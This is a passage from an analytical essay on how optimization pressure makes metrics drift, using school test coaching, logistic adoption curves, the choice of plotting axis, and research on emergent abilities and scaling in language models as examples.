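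Some of the spread may also come from the tests themselves. For most models, the committed agents had to win within a fixed number of rounds, so a share that would have succeeded later counted as a failure. Memory length and group size also differed for one model. But these details are unlikely to explain a range as wide as 2 to 67 per cent, and the direction of the change clearly mattered.

Such thresholds may not apply to metrics, so they are a doubtful basis for predicting, for example, that schools will abandon ordinary teaching once a quarter of them coach for the test. In a naming game, a new name is useless until other people use it, whereas coaching can raise a school's score even if no other school does it. If coaching brings a school a benefit worth 5 and has drawbacks worth 3, every school gains by coaching from the beginning, and there is no critical mass to reach.

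A threshold can appear if coaching becomes less risky as more schools do it. Suppose inspectors notice unusual schools, so that a coaching school also faces an expected penalty of 4 × (1 − s), where s is the share of schools that coach. Coaching is then worthwhile only if 5 − 3 is greater than 4 × (1 − s), so s must be above 50 per cent. If the penalty is 10 × (1 − s), the threshold is 80 per cent. The critical share therefore depends on the payoffs in a particular system, and the ministry could move it by changing its inspections. Citation clubs are closer to a naming game, because a member benefits only if the others cite back.

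The agents in the experiments' committed minority never gave up, whatever the consequences for them. A school may drop a coaching program if it sees no improvement, so 25 per cent of schools with a new program are not equivalent to 25 per cent that will never abandon it. The experiments also paired agents at random, whereas head teachers mostly compare themselves with nearby schools, so a coaching method could become standard in one district while remaining rare nationally.

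The two names in these games were also equally good, so switching between them produced no gap. A critical-mass experiment can show when a practice spreads, but not how much it harms the target.

### A model in which quality falls with adoption

A recent theoretical paper connects adoption directly to quality. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, considers people who choose between checking an AI system's work carefully and accepting it as it comes. The benefit to someone who delegates is

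U(n) = P(n)/C + r × n,

where n is the level of adoption, P is the quality of the results, C is the cost in time and effort, and r is the benefit of working the same way as others (unrelated to the correlation r above). Hila argues that quality may rise at first, but that beyond some critical level of adoption it falls, because undetected errors accumulate and people lose the ability to spot them.

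The formula shows why people might keep delegating as quality falls. In an example where n is the share of people who delegate, C is 0.5 and r is 2, quality might be 0.9 when 40 per cent delegate and 0.7 when 80 per cent do. The benefit to each person who delegates then rises from 2.6 to 3.0, because the added advantage of working like everyone else outweighs the loss of quality. An individual who looks only at that benefit has no reason to stop. Hila expects that institutions can change this by requiring people to disclose their use of AI and show where their results came from.

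Hila assumes the critical level rather than deriving it, and offers no data from which to estimate it. The paper also describes n as both a level of adoption and a number of users, a difference that would matter in any test of the model. If errors accumulate because few people are left to check them, quality should depend on the share who delegate, but if the cause is too much material to check, it should depend on the number of users and how much each produces.

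## Elapsed time

Most graphs of a society-wide metric have years on the horizontal axis. Exam boards and statistical offices date every figure they publish, so anyone can draw such a graph without surveying schools or deciding what counts as adoption.

Elapsed time does not measure effort or displacement. Suppose two districts introduced the same test five years ago, but one has coached its pupils ever since and the other began coaching last month. Elapsed time is five years for both, although their effort differs greatly and their results have probably moved by different amounts.

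### What changes during a year

A graph of test results against time combines the effects of everything that changes over the years. Teachers may learn how the test works, more schools may adopt test-preparation software, the software may use more computation, and events outside the schools may affect the results.

Suppose the gap equals the share of schools that use a program, multiplied by the points that the program adds to scores without adding any learning. Over five years, the gap doubles from 2 to 4 points. The share may have risen from 50 to 100 per cent while the program kept adding 4 points, or the share may have stayed at 50 per cent while the program's effect rose from 4 to 8 points. The graph of the gap is the same in both cases, but further adoption can widen the gap only in the second, because half of the schools still don't use the program.

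The pandemic is an example of outside change. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared American state tests with NAEP, the national low-stakes test. Between 2019 and 2022, average scores fell by 0.14 standard deviations on NAEP and 0.16 on the state tests. Neither average changed by as much as 0.1 in any of the two-year periods studied between 2009 and 2024. A graph of state scores by year therefore bends most sharply where schools closed, for reasons that have little to do with how hard anyone was working on the test.

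### S-shaped adoption

New practices often spread along an S-shaped curve. If schools copy one another, few switch at first because there are few users to copy, and few switch at the end because hardly any non-users remain. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the share s grows at the rate s × (1 − s)/T. This gives

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/T)),

where t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half and T, the time constant, sets the speed. The share is 10 per cent when (t − t₀)/T is −ln 9, or about −2.2, and 90 per cent when it is +2.2. Going from 10 to 90 per cent therefore takes about 4.4T.

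Now suppose the gap is proportional to the share and reaches 8 points at full adoption. The table shows how the rise would look on a 20-year graph.

| Time constant T | Time from 10% to 90% | Part of the graph's width | Largest rise in the gap within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2 years | 11% | 3.7 points |
| 2 years | 8.8 years | 44% | 1.0 point |
| 5 years | 22 years | More than all of it | 0.4 points |

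The first row looks like a sudden failure of the metric and the last row looks like slow erosion, but each additional school adds the same amount to the gap in both. How sudden the rise looks depends as much on the period plotted as on T. On a three-year graph, the rise in the first row would fill nearly three-quarters of the width and look gradual. The German petrol stations mostly adopted pricing software in a single summer, so any graph covering a decade would show something close to a step.

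Early in the curve, the share grows almost exponentially, taking 2.4T to go from 1 to 10 per cent. An analyst who has data only from this period has little evidence about when growth will slow or where it will stop.

### The saw-tooth in test scores

School tests usually take place once a year, so years are a natural axis for plotting their scores. Average scores often rise for several years under one form of a test, drop when a new form replaces it, and then rise again.

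*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) documents this in a large, poor urban school district in the United States. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and another from 1987, and people there regarded the results as high-stakes. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

The scores are grade equivalents for the median school. A school year counts as ten months, so a score of 4.3 is typical of a pupil three months into fourth grade. The national average for third-graders at that time of year was 3.7.

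| Year and test | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, old test | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| 1987, new test | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1990, new test | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1990, old test given again | 3.83 | 3.4 |
| 1990, old test, converted to newer norms | 3.7 | About 3.1 |

The mathematics score fell by five and a half months when the test changed, and had fully recovered by 1990. Part of the drop came from the scale. Publishers set grade equivalents by testing a national sample of pupils, and the new test's sample was seven years more recent and set a harder standard. Converting the old test's 1990 results to newer norms lowered them by a month or two. If the same correction applies to the 1986 score, the remaining drop of about four months is the part of the old score that did not carry over to a similar test.

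The four-month drop is not an exact measure of the false learning in the 1986 score. Pupils may score lower on an unfamiliar test than their knowledge warrants, so the first score on a new form can be too low, just as a well-rehearsed score can be too high. The study also has no scores from before 1986, so readers cannot express the drop as a fraction of the earlier rise.

The repeat of the old test is better evidence because the questions and norms were the same both times. Pupils in 1990 scored four months lower on it than pupils had in 1986. On the newer norms they scored 3.7, the same as the district's score on the new test in 1987, when that test was unfamiliar. Six months of improvement on the new test was therefore not visible in scores on the old one.

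Pupils might have tried less hard on a test that did not count. To check this, Koretz and colleagues gave other pupils a parallel version of the district's current test, also without consequences. Their scores were within a month of the official ones. Practice on the official test a few weeks earlier could have hidden some loss of effort, but probably not six months' worth.

In reading, by contrast, the score fell by eight months and barely recovered, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests. A large difference between the tests thus appeared in mathematics, where scores had climbed, but not in reading, although the same number of years had passed in both subjects. The contrast is less clear on a purpose-built test with other kinds of question, on which pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the district's test.

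Schools also differed widely after the same four years. In mathematics, 5 of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, while 5 others scored higher on the old test. The same elapsed time can therefore correspond to different gaps between the two tests, even within one district and one subject.

Robert Linn, one of the researchers, returned to the saw-tooth pattern in a 2000 review of school testing. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, which disputes that high stakes inflate scores, objects that the 1991 study covers a single unidentified district and unidentified tests. Koretz and colleagues had promised anonymity because taking part was politically risky, and another district withdrew because of that risk weeks before its pupils were due to sit the tests. The objection is fair, since nobody else can check the data, but it offers no other explanation for the lower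 scores on the old test.

The pattern also occurs in England. *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, from the exam regulator Ofqual, attributes the dip after a reform to teachers who are not yet used to the new content and formats. Ofqual adjusts grading so that the first pupils are not disadvantaged, so grades can stay level while performance falls and recovers. According to the education magazine Tes, an Ofqual study instead used the marks required for each grade as a sign of performance, and concluded that growing familiarity with the tests was a more likely cause of improvement than easier papers.

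Scores on an unchanged test do not rise in a standard pattern either. Education Week (2009) reported on a study of 55 series of state test scores, each at least six years long with no change to the test or the pass mark. Only 15 of them levelled off, although many people expect large gains in the first years and a plateau once schools have taught the new question formats and helped the pupils closest to passing. Knowing that a test is in its sixth year is therefore a poor guide to whether its scores are still rising.

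### Rates that depend on the interval

Analysts often summarize drift over time as a rate, such as points per year. Evolutionary biologists have found that such rates depend on the length of the interval measured. In 1983 the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich compared rates of change in animals' bodies, from breeding experiments that lasted a few years to fossil sequences that covered millions, and found faster rates over shorter intervals. One reason is that evolution often reverses. If the average beak size in a bird population increases during droughts and decreases in wet years, it changes quickly from one year to the next but hardly at all over a century.

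Another palaeontologist, Stephen Jay Gould, objected that much of the pattern is an artefact. A rate is a change divided by a time, so time appears on both axes of a graph of rates against time. Even if the size of a change were unrelated to the length of the interval, a change measured over 10 years would appear ten times as fast as one measured over 100. Researchers also measure selectively. They tend to overlook very small changes, which removes slow rates from the short intervals, and they rarely compare animals that no longer resemble each other, which removes fast rates from the long ones.

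How much a rate falls as the interval grows depends on the kind of change. When the interval becomes 100 times longer, the rate of a steady trend stays the same. The rate of a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go up or down, falls to about a tenth. If the total change stays the same, the rate falls to a hundredth.

Like the beaks, the mathematics scores in the American district have different rates of change over different intervals, all of them correct. The scores fell by 5.5 months in the year to 1987, then rose by 2 months per year until 1990. Over the whole four years, they rose by about a tenth of a month per year.

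Measurement error produces the artefact in school data too. Reardon and colleagues found that state tests rose faster than NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years. For a single state, the typical error in NAEP's two-year change was almost as large, at 0.047. This error comes from testing only a sample of pupils at the start and end, so it would be about the same over ten years. Per year, it amounts to 0.024 over two years but 0.005 over ten. A state with no drift would therefore seem to drift faster when the interval was short. An unluckily low result in the year shared by two consecutive changes also makes the first change too small and the next too large, so the two tend to offset each other. An earlier version of the analysis by Reardon and colleagues took this into account.

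Averaging over many states removes much of this error, but the excess of state tests over NAEP still varied, from 0.009 standard deviations in 2011–2013 to 0.086 in 2013–2015. The second figure comes from only 26 comparisons, because most states were changing their tests then. The researchers do not treat the excess as proof of inflated scores, since pupils may have learned more of what their state's test covers.

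Nobody knows whether such an excess would keep accumulating for decades, because few tests last long enough to show it. Only 64 per cent of the state series stayed comparable from one NAEP year to the next. If breaks occurred at random, about one series in ten would survive five such periods. The rate of drift in school tests probably depends on the interval, partly because of error and partly because each new test form undoes some of the earlier gains. The interval may matter less for citation counts, which have no new forms to interrupt the drift.

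### The changing content of a year

A long, unbroken series can still be misleading if a year contains more optimization than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's general capability index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the exact factor is hard for outsiders to check.

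Suppose test-preparation software improves in step with these models, and each unit of capability adds one point to the gap. If the models used to gain 10 units a year and now gain 19, the gap's yearly growth has also risen from 10 points to 19. A graph of the gap against years gets steeper as the metric fails faster, but a graph of the gap against capability is a straight line. The assumption that the software keeps pace is a strong one, because schools may not buy the newest models.

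The pace had changed before. METR also tracks the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that AI models complete in half of attempts. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019, a factor of 3.3 per year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for models released in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months, or more than tenfold per year, and notes that the choice of tasks could have affected the result.

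How much more effort a year now contains also depends on the kind of effort counted. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress may require AI to speed up researchers' work about tenfold, because labour is only one input, alongside computing power for training and experiments, and each improvement is harder to find than the last. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. On these estimates, the last year at Anthropic equalled about two earlier years of capability gains and perhaps ten of research labour. Growth in training computation did not speed up to match, so measuring it would not reveal the change.

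### When time is acceptable

Time works well as an axis when effort per year is steady. If every school spends 20 hours a year on coaching, five years means 100 hours, and the curve has the same shape whether the axis shows years or hours. Training steps are useful in the laboratory for much the same reason, because a run applies the same procedure at every step. Settings that only change the speed, like the level of competition in Braganza's long simulations, stretch or compress the curve along the time axis without changing where practices end up.

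If effort varies over time, a separate record of it can correct the time axis. Suppose schools coach each pupil for 10 hours in the first year, 10 in the second, 20 in the third and 40 in the fourth. After two years, they have done only a quarter of the 80 hours. A gap proportional to cumulative hours would seem to accelerate when plotted against years, but a ministry that had kept the timetables could plot it against cumulative hours and get a straight line.

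Such a record does not account for outside change, so the ministry needs a comparison over the same dates, such as a low-stakes test or districts where the results have no consequences. The ministry also has to mark each change of test form on the graph, because some of the earlier hours of coaching lose their value when the questions change.

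## How the choice of axis makes a curve look smooth or abrupt

As the coaching-hours example showed, whether a metric seems to fail gradually or suddenly can depend on the axis, and it also depends on what "suddenly" means.

### Meanings of "abrupt"

People call at least four kinds of change abrupt:

- A jump is a break in the curve. The gap is 2 points just before some value on the axis and 7 points just after it, and never anything in between.
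- A kink is a sudden change of slope in an unbroken curve. The gap grows by 1 point a year until some date and by 3 points a year from then on.
- A steep stretch has no break or kink, but most of the change falls within a small part of the axis.
- Hysteresis means that a change does not reverse when the pressure does. Schools start to coach when the stakes rise and carry on after the stakes fall back.

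*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes two kinds of phase transition from physics. In a first-order transition, a quantity jumps, as density does when water turns to vapour. In a second-order transition, a quantity grows continuously from zero once some threshold is past.

Inspectors who penalise unusual schools can produce hysteresis. In the earlier example, coaching had drawbacks worth 3 and an expected penalty that fell from 4 to zero as more schools coached. When no school coaches, a school gains by starting only if the benefit exceeds 7. When every school coaches, a school gains by stopping only if the benefit falls below 3. If the ministry raises the stakes until the benefit is 8 and then cuts them until it is 5, every school still coaches, although none did when the benefit was 5 on the way up. A plot of coaching against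 the stakes therefore needs two branches, one for rising stakes and one for falling. Rescaling the axis cannot merge them, because the same stakes can lead to two different outcomes.

### Jumps counted in years of progress

Part of a curve is steep only in comparison with something else. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how AI Impacts looked for sudden advances in the history of technology and measured each one against the earlier trend, by how long that trend would have taken to produce the same advance.

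In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers noted any discontinuity of more than 10 years and counted those of more than 100 years as large.

This definition has a clear unit, but it doesn't match the mathematical idea of a jump. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once, its discontinuity is zero. The size of a discontinuity also depends on the earlier trend, which the researchers chose by judgement. If they had used a recent, faster trend of 10 units a year, the same development would count as 15 years instead of 95.

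Incomplete records can also make a curve look abrupt. When the researchers knew only that an advance had happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015, so a gradual rise over those five years would appear as a single jump.

The same method works with units other than years. Suppose the gap in test scores has grown by 0.5 points a year and then grows by 6 points in one year. That is 12 years of growth in one, a discontinuity of 11 years. If schools also coached for 12 times as many hours that year as in earlier years, the gap grew by the same amount per hour as before, and the discontinuity measured in hours is zero.

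### What a change of axis preserves

Let x be a reading on the old axis, y the height of the curve there, and u the reading on the new axis. Suppose u depends on x continuously and rises whenever x rises, as log n does when n rises. Replotting then moves each point sideways and leaves its height alone. Some features of the curve always survive this:

- The points stay in the same order. If one point lies to the left of another, its x is smaller, so its u is smaller too.
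- Peaks keep their number and their height. A peak is a point that is higher than its neighbours on both sides, and those neighbours remain on the same sides at the same heights.
- Jumps keep their size. Suppose y approaches 2 as x approaches some value from the left, and 7 as x approaches it from the right. Because the change of axis is continuous, u approaches its own value from the same two sides, and y still approaches 2 and 7.

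The last argument also works in reverse, so the same change of axis cannot add a jump to an unbroken curve. If a curve has a jump on one axis but not on another, the relation between the two axes must have a break.

Slope does not survive. The new slope is

(slope against u) = (slope against x) / (rate at which u rises with x),

and that rate can be any positive number and can differ from point to point. A suitable axis can make any continuous rise look as steep or as gentle as one likes. Only the direction is safe, since a rise cannot become a fall.

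Curvature does not survive either. In their laboratory experiments, Gao and colleagues saw proxy scores that eventually grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of KL distance. If the proxy were exactly d and the target were d × (1 − 0.2 × d), the gap would be 0.2 × d². Against d, this gap curves upward and seems to accelerate. KL is d², so against KL the same gap is a straight line. (The real proxy scores were less tidy, and a straight line in d did not fit them well.)

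Merely stretching the axes can move the point where a rise seems to begin. Researchers who track plant growth by satellite often fit a logistic curve to vegetation greenness, and they may date the start of the season to the point where the curvature changes fastest. Jin (2026), in *Logistic vegetation trajectories and their implications for land surface phenology*, calculated that this point falls at 9.2 per cent of the full rise on axes that make the curve very shallow, and at 2.9 per cent on axes that make it a thousand times steeper. On a logistic adoption curve with a time constant of two years, the second figure would put the start of adoption about two and a half years earlier than the first.

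The choice of axis also changes how close a threshold appears. Suppose harm begins when software searches 1,024 drafts per lesson plan, and it now searches 32. On an ordinary axis, 32 is 3 per cent of the way from 1 to 1,024. On a logarithmic axis it is halfway, because 32 is five doublings from 1 and 1,024 is ten. The logarithmic axis is the better guide to how much time is left if the number of drafts doubles every year, and the ordinary axis is better if it grows by 32 every year.

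A kink is certain to survive a change of axis only if the change is smooth at that point, with a slope that is neither zero nor infinite. The change then divides the slopes on both sides of the kink by the same number, so the slopes remain different. But suppose the gap grows by 1 point a year until year five and by 3 points a year afterwards, because schools raised their coaching from 10 hours a year to 30. Changing the axis from years to total hours of coaching is not smooth at year five, because hours start accumulating faster there. The gap grows by 0.1 points per hour both before year five (1 divided by 10) and after it (3 divided by 30), so the kink disappears.

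When the input itself jumps, a plot against that input has no data for the values it skipped. Suppose the ministry buys licences for a test-preparation program, adoption rises overnight from 20 to 70 per cent of schools, and the gap rises from 2 to 7 points. The gap jumps when plotted against time, but a plot against adoption share has no points between 20 and 70 per cent. A straight line may fit the points on both sides, but nobody has observed the gap at 50 per cent adoption. The curve could peak there, or jump, as margins did in the petrol-station markets where they rose only at full local adoption.

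### One curve on six axes

The best-of-n formula from the laboratory makes a convenient sample curve. With the constants used earlier for illustration, it is

target = d × (1 − 0.2 × d).

As before, the target peaks at 1.25, when n is about 1,400, and falls back to zero when n is about 2 × 10¹¹.

Suppose n is 1 in year zero and doubles every year. The peak then comes near year 10.5 and the return to zero near year 37.5. Suppose also that the share of schools using the software follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at year 10.5 and a time constant of one year.

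| Axis | Reading at the peak | Reading at the return to zero | Part of the width before the peak | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 2.5 | 5 | 50% | Symmetrical hump |
| KL distance | 6.25 nats | 25 nats | 25% | Quick rise, slower fall |
| n | 1,400 | 2 × 10¹¹ | Less than 0.000001% | Spike at the left edge, then a long decline |
| log₁₀ n | 3.1 | 11.3 | 28% | Smooth hump |
| Years | 10.5 | 37.5 | 28% | The same smooth hump |
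| Adoption share | 50% | Just below 100% | 50% | Plateau with a cliff at the right edge |

Every row has one peak with a height of 1.25, as the rules require, and no row has a jump. Otherwise the plots have little in common. If the plot against n were a metre wide, the peak would lie about 7 nanometres from the left edge. Half of the fall would happen within about the first millimetre, and the other half over the rest of the metre. The plots against log n and against years have the same shape because, when n doubles every year, each year covers a fixed distance on the logarithmic scale.

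Gao and colleagues drew their graphs with a square-root scale for KL, which is equivalent to plotting against d. This choice is reasonable because the formula is simplest in terms of d, but it helps make the rise and fall look even. On a linear KL axis, the rise would take up only a quarter of the width.

The plot against adoption share is the most misleading for a ministry. Between 1 and 99 per cent adoption, the target stays between 1.14 and 1.25, so an official watching over that range would see little change and might conclude that the software was harmless. About 95 per cent of the fall occurs above 99 per cent adoption, so it looks abrupt on this axis. But the schools change gradually, because the fall from that point takes another 22 years and the target never loses more than about 0.07 in a year.

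The cliff appears because adoption almost stops while the search behind each lesson plan keeps growing. In a country with 2,000 schools, the logistic curve leaves fewer than one school without the software after about year 18. From then on, the recorded share stays at 100 per cent while the target drops from about 1.09 to zero. Because the share no longer rises over time, plotting against it is no longer a change of axis in the sense above, and the rest of the fall becomes a vertical line.

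The petrol stations would also show a sharp change at the 100 per cent edge, but there the change accompanied adoption itself. A ministry could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the target keeps moving after adoption is complete. If it does, something other than adoption is causing the change.

### Sudden abilities in language models

AI researchers have long had a similar dispute about abilities rather than failures. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They plotted test results for several families of models against the computation used in training. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until about 2 × 10²² FLOP and then improved sharply. On the knowledge test MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing,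 while some trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

The logarithmic axis on these graphs makes the gains look more sudden, because it lengthens the flat part of the curve and compresses the rise. On a linear axis ending at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, every model up to 10²² FLOP would fit into the first 2 per cent of the width, so the flat part would almost vanish and the rise would spread over the rest. In the best-of-n example, taking logarithms had the opposite effect and turned a spike into a hump.

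Wei and colleagues also replotted the MMLU results for the Gopher and Chinchilla model families against the number of parameters and against perplexity on a standard collection of text. The curves for computation and perplexity looked alike because the two quantities were closely correlated in those models, but the researchers warned that the correlation might not last.

Models can cross a threshold at the same amount of computation but with different numbers of parameters. Gopher and Chinchilla both rose above chance on many MMLU subjects at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, but Gopher had 280 billion parameters at that point and Chinchilla only 70 billion. Computation doesn't reliably predict the threshold either. On 14 other tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while older models that were larger and had used more computation did not. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergence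 is probably best seen as "a function of many correlated variables".

### The vertical axis

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden gains came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit sum and earns a point only if every digit is right. If each digit is independently right with probability p, the chance of a point is p⁵.

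| Chance that each digit is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

As p rises, the number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the chance of a perfect answer stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. In this model, p rises smoothly with the number of parameters, so the steep climb comes from the scoring rule.

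The tests in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" support its argument that the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look abrupt. On two arithmetic tasks, GPT-3 models improved gradually when the researchers counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers. When the researchers used more test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Only four GPT-3 models were available for the arithmetic tests, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so a smooth rise between those two sizes would look like a leap.

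School statistics have the same problem. Suppose marks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the pass mark is 60, and the average mark rises steadily from 50 to 70. The pass rate goes from 2 to 98 per cent, and most of that change comes while the average is between 55 and 65. A pass mark also turns a single pupil's steady improvement into a jump from fail to pass, which no continuous change of the horizontal axis can do.

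Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six tasks, they found that small models were already assigning more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. They thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require getting every digit of a long answer right. But classification is also marked all-or-nothing, so looking for sudden gains under continuous scoring would be a stronger reply.

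### Pretraining loss as the horizontal axis

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this and also changed the horizontal axis to pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity on a model's training text. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same body of text and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Plotted against loss, the results for models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a large model trained on less text if both had the same loss.

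On eight of the 12 sets, results improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of math word problems, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" after this point, which describes a kink. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* calls the same result a sharp increase, which a reader could easily take for a jump.

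The kink remained under two continuous measures, the probability given to the right answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 25 per cent has a Brier score of 0.75, and none of the models scored better than that until the loss reached the threshold. So steady improvement on a continuous measure is not always evidence of growing ability.

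The threshold carries over to model size by the rule for kinks. With a fixed amount of training text, loss falls smoothly as models grow. Suppose

loss = 1.7 + (N₀/N)^0.25,

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is 100 million. The loss reaches 2.2 at 1.6 billion parameters, so a kink at a loss of 2.2 is also a kink at 1.6 billion. The slope beyond it changes, because the next reduction of 0.1 in the loss takes 2.3 billion more parameters and the one after that takes another 8.4 billion.

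Loss is a better axis than computation or size because it puts models of different sizes on one curve. But losses from different laboratories are not directly comparable, for the same reasons that perplexities are not. Even among Meta's LLaMA models, the largest did worse early in training than smaller ones with the same loss in published results, possibly because Meta had smoothed its graphs. The relation between loss and performance can also stop holding after reinforcement learning, as it did for GPT-4o and o3.

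A good axis also does not guarantee an orderly curve. Other researchers had found that results on many tasks follow a simple function of pretraining loss, but *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the 46 tasks it examined. On the others, results got worse with scale, changed direction, followed no clear trend, varied erratically or improved suddenly.

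### Later evidence on sudden gains

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly settled on a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some emergent abilities but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings. For example, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measured how much more probability a model assigns to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. For most kinds of grammar, this continuous measure improved over the same part of training as accuracy did.

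The same study found that overall training loss fell smoothly while different kinds of grammar improved at different times. A total can change smoothly even when its parts change suddenly, because many small steps at different times add up to a gentle slope. A national average can likewise rise smoothly while individual schools change suddenly, so a smooth national curve is weak evidence of how suddenly a school can change. Barez and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in experiments where many components of a model each developed gradually but together produced a sharp change in behaviour.

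To address doubts about logarithmic axes, Hong and Hong looked for sudden changes on a linear axis of training steps. In a very small model trained on Shakespeare, they found a point where the output changed from fragments to recognisable words, although the loss curve showed nothing unusual. A steep change can therefore appear without a logarithmic axis, but this doesn't make the change abrupt in any absolute sense, because another axis could still stretch it out.

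Chance may explain some of the sudden gains. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, varying only model size and the random starting values, then tested them on longer sums than those in training. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, models that had learned the method and models that had not. As size increased, the share of successes grew gradually, while the most common score jumped from low to high. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure of error.

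Suppose every model scores either 0 or 100, and each increase in size raises the chance of scoring 100 by 10 percentage points. The average score over many models of each size then rises by 10 points with each increase. A laboratory that trained only one model at each size would see only scores of 0 and 100, and might well conclude that the ability appears suddenly at a particular size.

Zhao and colleagues did find one sudden change in the probabilities. No model with fewer than three layers succeeded, and the group of successful models appeared all at once at three layers. But layers come in whole numbers, so they couldn't look for a gradual change between two layers and three.

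The timing of a jump also varies randomly between training runs. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes. On a task that required copying a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. These versions were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the rise took less than about 1 per cent of training. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at very different times, and some small models never learned it.

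The sudden rise happened because the model learned which earlier words to attend to. When Baherwani and colleagues copied those patterns of attention into the version saved just before the rise, that version recovered most of the missing performance. This is better evidence of a real change inside the model than the shape of any curve, because it does not depend on the choice of axes.

A country's school system is like a single training run because it has only one history. If its gap suddenly widens, the pressure may have crossed a threshold, or somebody may have discovered a trick that was almost as likely to be found five years earlier. Comparing districts that do not copy one another could help separate these explanations. A threshold would make the gap widen at about the same measured pressure in each district, whereas with chance discoveries the pressure and the date would both vary.

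## Testing whether an axis is a good one

A ministry can also use districts that do not copy one another to test whether the axis is a good one. If the axis is route-independent, districts that reach the same reading in different ways will have the same gap. The ministry can check this by having districts take different routes to the same reading and comparing their gaps.

### The route-independence test

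Suppose the axis is total hours of coaching per pupil. Some districts coach for 40 hours in a single year, and others for 10 hours a year over four years. If the gap is 4 points in both groups, the axis passes at 40 hours for those two routes. It could still fail for a third group that spent its 40 hours on a different method, so the routes tested should vary as much as possible.

The curve can bend. *Cumulative emissions accounting of greenhouse gases due to path independence* (Seshadri, 2020) shows this for global warming, where counting total emissions works as long as different emission paths follow nearly the same curve. Rescaling the axis, for example from hours to the logarithm of hours, cannot change the result of the test, because points that had the same reading before will still have the same reading afterward.

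If an axis fails because the points fall on two or more separate curves, it is probably missing a second variable. Pretraining loss put language models of different sizes on one curve, but according to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), models trained on different text follow different curves. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same pattern even when researchers randomize the models' architecture. The missing variable is the training text, and loss works well with a separate curve for each text. KL distance failed in a similar way when Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning.

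However, KL can pass the test for a different outcome. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied how much models lose of their earlier abilities when they learn a new task. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on example answers, but it also moved the models a shorter KL distance, measured on the new task, and that distance accounted for the difference. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an R² of 0.96 for the relation between KL distance and forgetting across several versions of both methods. An axis is therefore route-independent only for a particular outcome and a particular set of routes. An axis that predicts how much history pupils forget while they cram for a mathematics test may not predict the gap in their mathematics scores.

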